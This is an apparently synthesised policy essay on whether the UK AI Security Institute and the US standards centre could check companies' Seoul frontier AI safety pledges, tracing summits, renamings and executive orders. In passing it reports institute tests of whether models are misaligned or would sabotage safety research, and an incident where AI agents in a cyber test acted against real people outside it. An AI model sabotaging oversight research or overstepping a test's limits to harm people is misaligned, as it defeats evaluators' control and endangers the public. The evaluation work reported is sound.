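# National AI safety institutes as monitors of summit pledges

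## What was promised at the AI summits, and why would a national institute check it?

Since November 2023, governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence, where the companies that build the most capable systems have made promises about frontier models. These are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The fullest set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to test their frontier models for severe risks, to decide in advance how much risk is too much, and to publish a safety framework explaining how they do both.

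A summit pledge is a promise that a company or government makes voluntarily at an AI summit. No international body checks whether anyone keeps these pledges. Two national bodies are the most likely candidates to do this, because their staff already test unreleased models. The AI Security Institute (the UK institute), a directorate of a British government department, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the US centre) was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Both see a model before its release only if the developer agrees.

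### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The UK held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand, the UK government had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). On the first day, the countries attending agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) presents as a shared recognition of AI's opportunities and risks.

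On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten AI firms (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) to discuss testing. China was not in the group. The meeting produced a more specific document, the UK government's chair's statement *Safety Testing* (2023). In it, governments recognised a growing role in seeing that someone other than the developer evaluates frontier models before and after release. Each government would look only to models developed in its own country, act under its own laws, and share results with other countries where that was safe and appropriate. Countries where a model is used but was not developed remained responsible for protecting their own citizens. The UK government announced the result as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe.

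The first national institutes date from the same two days. The UK launched its institute in the chair's statement, and its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. The UK also offered to help other countries build their own testing bodies. The US government announced its institute at NIST that week. Both institutes are about six months older than the Seoul commitments, so their founders cannot have designed them to check those commitments.

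The UK and South Korea hosted the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day. They included the large American developers, but also Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The full text, which survives in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, fits on about two pages. It has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes:

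- Companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. They set risk thresholds, levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further protection, and say what they will do when a model gets there. In the extreme case, where no protection brings the risk back below the threshold, they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
- Companies are accountable for developing and deploying these models safely, which in practice means assigning people, responsibilities and money to the task.
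- Companies are appropriately transparent about all this to outsiders, governments included.

Each company was to show how it had done so by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Governments also committed to develop proposals on risk thresholds by the same date, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced at the close of the Seoul meeting.

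Four more companies have since signed, for a total of twenty. The UK government last added names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

That summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was the deadline for the frameworks, and many appeared around then. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published documents. Its *Common Elements* (2025), from that March, covered nine policies that the previous edition had not. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve signatories with a framework and six without one. The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind.

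The summit itself did little with them. The final statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), covers access to AI, jobs, energy and public-interest projects. Its signatories commended the earlier summits, including Seoul, and added that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement contains no assessment of any company's framework and no plan for one. Transformer's *Leaked*, a report on a draft from the week before, had already complained that the text barely mentioned AI risks. The United States and the United Kingdom, the two countries with the best-placed testing bodies, did not sign. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that their reasons were very different, and that the UK declined partly because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

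India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States, the UK and China all endorsed the declaration, along with 89 other countries and organisations. Its text may help to explain why so many did, since it uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions Bletchley or Seoul (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Companies made a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture*, a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and several Indian developers among the firms behind them. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that there are two commitments. Companies will publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and they will strengthen testing in languages and cultural settings that developers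 have neglected. Both may be useful, but neither concerns severe risks or thresholds. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained to Nolan that risks from child safety to loss of control were discussed in the corridors but missing from the official outcome.

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the meeting as a shift in the international agenda from safety to adoption and development. That seems right. The Seoul commitments remain the most demanding promises companies have made at a summit, but the later summits that might have followed up on them have focused on other subjects.

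### No treaty, no inspector, no penalty

The Seoul commitments are explicitly "voluntary", and companies rather than states signed them, so there is no treaty for a court to apply. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their reasons. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs and qualifies, among other things, the commitments to take account of outside evaluations and to consult a company's own government on thresholds.

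The AGORA text provides for three partial forms of review of the result. The company reviews itself through its internal governance. The public sees what the company publishes, which can leave out anything that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. "Trusted actors", including the company's home government or a body appointed for the purpose, get more detail in confidence, as appropriate. Under the last paragraph, companies should explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they adhere to their frameworks, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders do.

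One sentence in the notes at the end points the other way: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Someone involved in the drafting evidently wanted a promise that an outsider could test. But the document doesn't specify who would do the assessing. It also names no body to receive complaints, sets no date after the French summit, and places no obligation on a company that breaks its promises.

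The commitments define a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. That is the United States for eleven of the twenty signatories and the UK for none, unless Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is counted separately from its American parent. So although the UK government co-wrote the commitments, its institute has no special claim under them to see anything, and would have to be invited in as another trusted actor. The US centre has a better claim on paper because it is part of the home government of the companies that matter most, but that claim covers only what a company thinks it appropriate to share.

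The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in the official UK government announcement, but said that regulation would have to accompany them. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, hoped that companies would build links with the "AI Safety Institute", which was about as close as anyone came that day to naming a body to check the commitments. In *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly reported asking the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, since there were already reports of developers not giving the access they had agreed to at Bletchley. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

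Outside groups have monitored the pledges without being asked. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, published a tracker of the Seoul promises eight days after the Paris summit and concluded that most of the companies had fallen short. The nonprofit SaferAI has graded the companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks than before but "weak teeth": some still lacked numerical thresholds, a properly independent audit or a clear statement of who decides. This monitoring costs governments nothing, but it relies largely on what companies choose to publish. Outsiders can read in a framework that a company promises to test, before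 release, whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the tests on a particular model were any good or took place before the decision to release it.

### Pledge and review

Political scientists use the term "pledge and review" for an arrangement in which each party writes its own promise and others then examine how it did. The best-known case is the Paris climate agreement of December 2015, which is unrelated to the Paris AI summit. The earlier Kyoto regime relied on targets and timetables. Under the Paris agreement, each state instead offers its own contribution to cutting emissions, and the parties take stock every few years in the hope that exposure and embarrassment will lead states to promise more. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016) call this a decisive break with Kyoto. They also argue that governments reached agreement by accepting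 vague obligations and wide discretion, and that many will be tempted to use the vagueness to do less.

As in the climate agreement, those making the Seoul commitments set their own targets, since each company writes its own thresholds into its own framework. The commitments seem to have the same weakness, too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's grading exercise, found the wording so loose in places that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Seoul also lacks the climate agreement's formal reporting and scheduled stocktake. The AI companies had only a publication deadline, followed by a summit that took note.

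A proper review stage might not change much. Justin Melnick, a political scientist at New York University, has built a formal model in which leaders put no more expected effort into a global public good with pledge and review than without it, because they trade international cooperation off against their own political survival. Keohane and Oppenheimer are less pessimistic, but they also focus on domestic politics. They think the effect of the climate agreement depends on whether groups at home that favour climate action can use it as leverage. On both accounts, the effect of a review depends on what people do with it.

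### Who would press a company to keep its word?

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai states this idea most clearly in *Why Comply?* (2005). Dai takes up the long-standing question of why states comply with burdensome agreements when there is mostly no international authority to enforce them. Dai looks for the answer in domestic politics, whereas the usual answers concern what other states might do. An international agreement benefits some people within a country and harms others. A treaty on acid rain, for example, costs power stations money but protects people who live among the dying forests. Those who gain from compliance have a reason to punish a government that doesn't comply, and in a democracy they have a means of doing so.

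In Dai's game-theoretic model, a government's decision to comply depends on these domestic groups' electoral leverage, roughly how much the government stands to lose if they turn against it, and their informational status, or how well they can tell whether it is complying. The logic suggests that neither is enough alone. Voters who could bring down a minister cannot respond to evasion they cannot detect, and a ministry can safely ignore well-informed experts who have no influence over votes. Dai illustrates the model with the European acid rain regime and argues that an international institution that cannot punish anybody may still influence a government through its domestic public.

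A domestic compliance constituency is a group with a reason and some means to press for an international promise to be kept. *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a post on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva, draws on a working paper by Stephen Chaudoin to argue that people who stand to lose from compliance can also mobilise, and that more information may rouse them too. *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (Dai 2006) includes competing groups in its model, so democratic pressure can work for or against compliance depending on which group is stronger. The blog post also raises an older doubt, that states mostly join agreements they would have kept anyway. A similar doubt applies to AI companies. OpenAI had adopted its framework the year before Seoul, so its having one in 2025 is poor evidence that the pledge changed anything.

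Dai's model applies only loosely to AI, because it is about governments and the Seoul promises come from companies. Pressure on a company can come from its home government, which may legislate, withhold contracts or just telephone, or directly from its customers, staff and investors. Either way, the balance of interests seems to work against compliance. Nearly everyone would gain a little from a careful release of a dangerous model, but hardly anyone would gain enough to organise around it. The few people who lose from a delay know exactly how much they lose and have access to ministers, some of whom already agree with them. Nolan reported that at New Delhi the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected the idea of centralised oversight of AI.

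The information problem is worse than with acid rain. Anyone with a laboratory can measure sulphur in a lake, but users can't tell whether a model went through every promised test or skipped half of them. A breach may leave no trace until something goes wrong. This is the best argument for involving a national institute, which has technical staff, sometimes gets early access to the model, and has no product to sell. In Dai's terms, it could raise the informational status of everybody else.

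An institute could not give them leverage, because it has no votes or customers to withdraw. It is also part of a government, and its own minister may not want to hear the answer. Information also doesn't help a constituency that never receives it. If testers send their findings only to the developer and a few officials, whether a broken pledge has any consequences depends on those officials.

### Monitor, enforcer, regulator

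Much of the argument about these institutes goes wrong because people use "oversight" for three different jobs. A monitor finds out whether someone kept a promise. An enforcer imposes consequences for breaking it. A regulator has legal power to do both. METR's list of frameworks is a small example of monitoring. A large customer that refused to buy from companies without a framework would be an enforcer, even if it never tested a model. Regulators have begun to appear too. Stelling and colleagues note that a Californian law, SB 53, sets fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

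Bletchley gave the UK institute, and by extension its American counterpart, a task that is not quite any of these. They were to test models and do research. Testing finds out how dangerous a model is. Monitoring a pledge means setting what the company did beside what it said it would do, and a model can be fairly harmless although its maker broke every promise about testing it, or alarming although the maker kept them all. To hold a developer to a summit pledge, an institute would need four things:

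1. **A mandate to check pledges.** Someone with authority over the institute has to make the comparison between promise and conduct part of its work. Otherwise its staff may notice a breach while testing and have no reason to write it down.
2. **Access to the evidence.** That means the model, early enough to matter, and also the company's records: which tests it ran, when it ran them, what they showed and who decided that the result was below the threshold.
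3. **Freedom to publish.** The institute must be able to name the company and the broken promise without the consent of either the company or a minister. On Dai's account this is how a finding reaches people who might act on it.
4. **A consequence for a breach.** Somebody has to make the company pay, in money, contracts, reputation or permission to release. It need not be the institute, but it has to be someone the company expects to act.

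## What are the UK and US institutes charged to do, and what did renaming them change?

Neither institute has the job of checking whether companies keep their pledges. The US centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six tasks, none of which mentions summits, the Seoul commitments or safety frameworks. The mission and list of work on the home page of the UK's AI Security Institute don't mention them either. Staff at both bodies test models, study risks and write guidance, and may come across a broken pledge while doing so.

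Since the Seoul summit, the UK institute has changed its name once and the US centre twice, and neither name now includes the word "safety". The two governments may no longer care much whether companies keep their safety promises, or ministers may have changed only the names while staff kept testing models, and tested more of them.

### No law of their own

Neither institute has a statutory footing, because no act of the legislature sets its existence, duties or powers, so a minister can change them at will. Ministers created the UK institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and could merge or close it without asking Parliament. The US centre is a level further down, in NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it in June 2025 with a written statement, and a week later NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the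 centre would continue to operate inside the agency.

An executive order is no more secure a basis for an institute. President Biden signed one on AI two days before the Bletchley summit, and President Trump rescinded it on the day he returned to office, 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The US institute survived because the new administration chose to keep it.

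| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, part of the Department of Commerce |
| Legal basis | Decision of ministers | Decision of the Commerce Secretary |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | No figure on its official page |
| Budget | "Substantial", with no sum on its home page | No figure on its official page |
| Main work | Testing models, research on safeguards and alignment, advice to governments | Voluntary agreements and testing, security guidance, assessment of foreign models |
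| Power to demand a model or stop a release | None | None |
| Task of checking summit pledges | None | None |

The British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial online reference page, gives the American institute's initial budget as $10 million. Both figures are old and don't cover quite the same things, but they suggest that the US, which has most of the frontier developers, started with a much smaller testing budget.

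The UK institute tells potential recruits on its home page that it has "priority access to top models", but does not say there that the access is voluntary. The US centre, by contrast, uses the word "voluntary" in its task list for both its agreements with developers and the standards it helps industry write.

### The UK institute: from safety to security

The government's founding paper of November 2023 charged the institute with testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and helping governments, companies and researchers exchange information. The tests were to cover dangerous capabilities, the systems' security, loss of human control, and harms to society such as biased outputs and manipulation. The paper also said that the institute would not be a regulator, which ruled out an enforcement role from the start.

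National security was already part of the UK institute's work before it was renamed the AI Security Institute. In October 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it described its mission as developing "an empirical understanding of frontier AI safety". In the same post, it argued that state evaluators were especially well placed to assess risks to national security.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. According to the government's announcement, the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute would not focus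 on freedom of speech. Kyle also said that its work would not change, which seems inconsistent with the rest of the announcement unless he meant its core work.

Official accounts disagree about when the UK institute was renamed and whether its mandate broadened or narrowed. The OECD policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates the renaming to January 2025, which is wrong, and attributes it to a broader mandate that covers security as well as safety. In its review of 2025, the institute instead calls the mandate "a clearer, more focused remit". Both descriptions are partly right, because the government added security to the institute's mandate and also told it to focus its work.

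The renamed UK institute added crime to the subjects it covers. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's running list of publications, includes a post on AI-enabled crime from mid-2025, an account of work against AI-generated child abuse material from December 2025, and a method from early 2026 for measuring how far models help with fraud. The institute already covered weapons and hacking before the change, and had reported on tests of models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities in May 2024.

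It is harder to find what the institute dropped. The founding paper listed work on bias, which fits poorly with the word "security", but that work may never have become a programme, because the institute's list has no item devoted to bias either before or after February 2025. Other research on AI's effects on society has continued, though most of it would not count as "security" in the strict sense. Since the renaming, the institute has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, and why they flatter users.

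The institute's work on companies' safety frameworks, the work closest to the summit pledges, does seem to stop after the renaming. In September 2024, five months before the Seoul deadline, the institute called for submissions to an invitation-only conference for AI companies and researchers, meant to speed up the design and use of these frameworks. On 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, it released papers on how safety cases could help developers act on their frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Kyle announced the new name four days later, and no later item in the list, through October 2026, has companies' safety frameworks as its stated subject.

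I would be cautious about blaming the name, though, since the deadline for the frameworks had also just passed.

 The institute had been helping companies to write the documents, and by then most of those that meant to write one had done so.

Meanwhile, the institute's testing work grew. The institute had more than 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has over 100 technical staff. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards. In 2026, the institute published results on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and signed a new collaboration agreement with Microsoft.

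Some of the institute's growth is in AI safety in the older sense of the term. In November 2025 it reported on tests of whether several of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers did not intend. By February 2026 its alignment research fund had reached £27 million, including contributions from outside partners, and supported 60 projects. That April it published a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research if given the chance.

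The one clear interruption to the institute's work since the renaming was caused by a cyber test, not by the renaming. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people outside the test. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and by 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

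### Best practice instead of requirements

The AI Security Institute has recently moved a little closer to saying how developers should behave. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister told the UN General Assembly that the UK would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and "with appropriate transparency". On 12 October the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which describes the practices its staff think developers most urgently need. The staff argue that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear during development, before release.

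In the same statement, the institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" but wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. The resulting best practice could later inform formal technical standards.

The institute has no power to mandate anything, so the disclaimer changes nothing legally. It does make clear that developers should treat the document as advice from a body that depends on their cooperation. The disclaimer is also consistent with the founding paper, so it isn't evidence that the institute has retreated since 2023.

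Best practice could still help whoever ends up checking the loosely worded Seoul commitments. If the institute and the developers agreed on what a good developer records and discloses, outsiders could compare a company's conduct with a specific standard. But a company that fell short of that standard would not necessarily have broken its Seoul commitments, and the institute has not offered to make the comparison.

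### The US centre: from safety to innovation

The American change went further than the UK's. When the Commerce Department announced its institute in November 2023, the planned work included developing standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, developing ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and providing test environments where researchers could study emerging risks. PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute*, quoting the news site Nextgov, describes the institute as an office for understanding and defining AI's risks and offering guidance on reducing them.

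The US institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name after the change of administration. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Two days before the Axios report, Lutnick told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, and added, "we’re not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

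On 3 June Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The statement complained of "censorship and regulations", as CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes it, and made the centre industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Its tasks, which have barely changed since, are to:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
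- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people adopt foreign systems, and how international competition stands;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
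- develop tests and carry them out with other agencies, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help to ensure that the United States dominates international standards.

The centre keeps the earlier institute's voluntary agreements, testing and guidance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the announcement for that reason. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the group's president, Brad Carson, called it a continuation of the core mission under a new name. Carson added that lawmakers still had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

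The additions matter more for summit pledges. Two of the six tasks are mainly about foreign systems and competition, and much of the centre's published work comes from them. In 2026 the centre assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and joined the UK institute in testing the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu AI. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, so the centre didn't need the company's permission to test it. American officials examined a signatory's model closely, but under a task that gave them no reason to check whether the company had kept its Seoul commitments.

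"Demonstrable risks" is also narrower than it looks, because the examples are all ways people might use a model to do harm. They don't include loss of control, which the UK institute studies at length, although the words "such as" allow for it. The centre may since have gone beyond these examples. NIST has published key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced systems. It is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

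The last task is the hardest to reconcile with monitoring. Officials who must protect American companies from foreign rules would find it awkward to announce that one of those companies had broken an international promise, since a foreign government could cite the finding as a reason to regulate. However, the centre is also industry's point of contact and has technical staff, so it is an obvious place for American companies to send the confidential detail that the Seoul commitments mention. The tasks leave the centre free to receive such information but do not require it to compare the information with the pledge.

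The centre worked with more developers after it was renamed. The original institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In spring 2026 the Commerce Department announced that the centre would also evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release, California Insider reported. By that June all five companies had submitted models to the centre for security testing, the law firm Taft wrote in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

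### From AI to SI

The centre got its third name from a decision that had little to do with it. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and had put two alternatives to a vote on social media. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and attaches the new term to it (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). It exempts old rules, contracts and grants.

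NIST last modified its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the following afternoon. The page was published in 2017, but its current title dates from 2026. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's tasks hardly changed between its second and third names, so a comparison of its mandates can treat the two as one. Apart from replacing "AI" with "SI", the new text differs from Lutnick's 2025 statement mainly in saying that the centre works on standards with "NIST staff", where the statement named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, preserves some of the earlier wording.

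### What Executive Order 14409 gives the centre to do

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed four months earlier, on 2 June 2026, matters more. It followed several months in which new models had shown how good AI was becoming at finding flaws in software. The order sets out how the federal government should examine such models before their release, and it does not mention the centre.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets a 60-day deadline for the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, an intelligence agency) and the Department of Homeland Security. By then, they must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must also work with developers to design a voluntary framework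 that lets a company ask whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The three departments must consult several officials while they build all this, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. The NSA's director makes the determination on covered models. The order lists the officials the director should consult about that, and none are from Commerce.

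The division of labour follows partly from the centre's mandate, since Lutnick had given it unclassified tests and the new process is classified, but it leaves the centre with a marginal role in its own field. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the section the order's most consequential for developers and points out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA would both set the standard and decide which models met it, and that no outsider could catch its mistakes.

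The order does not make the government a monitor of the Seoul commitments either. Unlike the companies' own risk thresholds, the order's threshold is used only to identify models the government would like to see early. It is classified and covers only cyber capabilities, and a company does not break any promise if its model crosses it.

The order also does not oblige anyone to take part. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft included a mandatory 90-day review and would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, but that Trump called off the signing on 21 May. The final version expressly rules out using the section to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers could decline to participate. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear who has the resources to do the technical work.

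In practice the centre has a larger role than the text suggests. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes it as part of the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. According to the same story, which relays an October report by The Information, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly about six months earlier. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

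Kratsios is the science adviser who rejected centralised oversight of AI at the New Delhi summit. The centre's director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a Taiwanese article based on Reuters. A body that changes managers this often can still run good tests, but it would struggle to monitor a company's promises, which requires following them for several years.

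### How much did the new names change?

Neither the UK nor the US institute has ever been charged with holding companies to their safety promises. Both were set up before the Seoul summit, and neither country has added the task since, under governments of different parties. The current task lists don't mention summit pledges, but the renamings did not remove them.

For the UK, the evidence mostly supports the other reading. The institute has more staff and tests more models, on a wider range of questions, than it did as a safety institute. It still studies misalignment and loss of control, the subjects most at risk from a narrow definition of security. The best evidence against this reading is the lack of follow-up work on safety frameworks. After helping companies write their frameworks, the institute went back to testing models. Checking whether the companies followed those frameworks would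 have been the natural next step if it had wanted to become a monitor.

The American case is more mixed. Testing grew there too, at least as measured by the number of companies taking part, and the centre still works with its British counterpart. But the 2025 text changed whose interests the centre serves, and later changes have moved decisions about testing towards the NSA and the White House. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift of federal attention from safety to security. That seems right for priorities but too strong for the tests themselves, because a test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon is much the same whether it is called a safety test or a security test.

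The change of vocabulary has also spread beyond the two countries. The network that links the institutes of ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026, two years after companies made their commitments there. According to the AI Security Institute (2026), they discussed how to evaluate AI agents and completed their first guidance on best practice. This work is useful for testing models, but governments would have to decide separately to use it to check whether companies have kept their commitments.

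The US government recently had a chance to make such a decision at home. On the day he renamed the technology, Trump also announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed by executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, all of which had accepted the Seoul commitments. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls to make their systems behave as intended, and outside auditors to check that the controls work. These promises needed a monitor, and the government already had a testing centre with agreements covering most of the signatories. Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and said that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, but didn't say who would sit on it. The companies can apparently choose their own auditors, and they don't have to publish what the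 auditors find.

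## Which pledges can be checked, and have companies kept them?

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had done so. Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder, because most of the evidence is in the company's own files. For most of the eight commitments, a national institute could test a model thoroughly and still not know whether the developer had kept the commitment.

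The table summarises the commitments from the text that AGORA preserves.

| Commitment | Evidence of a breach | Who holds the evidence | Would testing the model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I.** Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | No assessment, or one dated after the release | The company. Outside testers know when they got the model | No |
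| **II.** Set and explain thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from the home government "as appropriate". Check how close each model is | A framework without thresholds, or no record of the checks | The public can read the thresholds. The company has the checks | Partly, if a model has crossed a threshold and the company has not noticed or reported it |
| **III.** Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased models from theft | No such plan, or safeguards missing in practice | The public can read the plan. The company knows its own security | Partly. Tests can expose weak refusals and filters, but not poor security |
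| **IV.** Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Do not develop or deploy it if safeguards cannot keep the risk below that level | A release, or further training, without an assessment that the remaining risk is acceptable | The company | Not on its own |
| **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all this, and take account of best practice | Shrinking teams or budgets, outdated methods | The company and its staff | No |
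| **VI.** Adhere to commitments I–V, and assign people and resources to them | Any breach of I–V, or nobody in charge | The company and its staff | Only where it reveals a breach of II or III |
| **VII.** Be open with the public about I–VI, within limits. Share more with trusted actors, including the home government, "as appropriate" | Missing reports, or nothing sent in confidence | The public can see what is missing. The company and its home government know the rest | No |
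| **VIII.** Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess risks, the framework and adherence to it | No explanation | The public. Outside testers know whether they took part | No |

The last column contains so many noes because the commitments mostly concern the company's conduct, which a test of the model cannot show.

Besides promising to publish a framework, the companies affirm a list of good practices in the introduction to the commitments. These include publicly reporting what a model can do, what its limits are and what people should not use it for. The list has no deadlines, so a company that publishes its report a month after releasing the model can argue that it has kept the promise.

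### "As appropriate" and the home government

The words "as appropriate" in commitment I let a company decide whether to assess a model during training and whether to consider outside results, so a company that did neither could say that neither was appropriate.

Some pledges have no such qualifier. Companies must assess a model before deploying it, set thresholds, and explain what role outsiders play. A monitor would do well to check these first.

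Commitments I, II and VII refer to home governments, so they give the UK institute no claim of its own on American companies. Commitment I also covers independent evaluators and any other bodies the home government considers appropriate, so the US government could in principle nominate the UK institute. Commitment VIII refers to governments in general, but under it companies promise only to explain what part governments play.

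### What a test of capabilities would miss

In Commitment IV, the strongest of the eight, a company promises to go ahead with a model only if it assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards is below its threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it promises to abandon the model. A national institute that wanted to know whether a company had broken this promise might begin by testing what the model can do.

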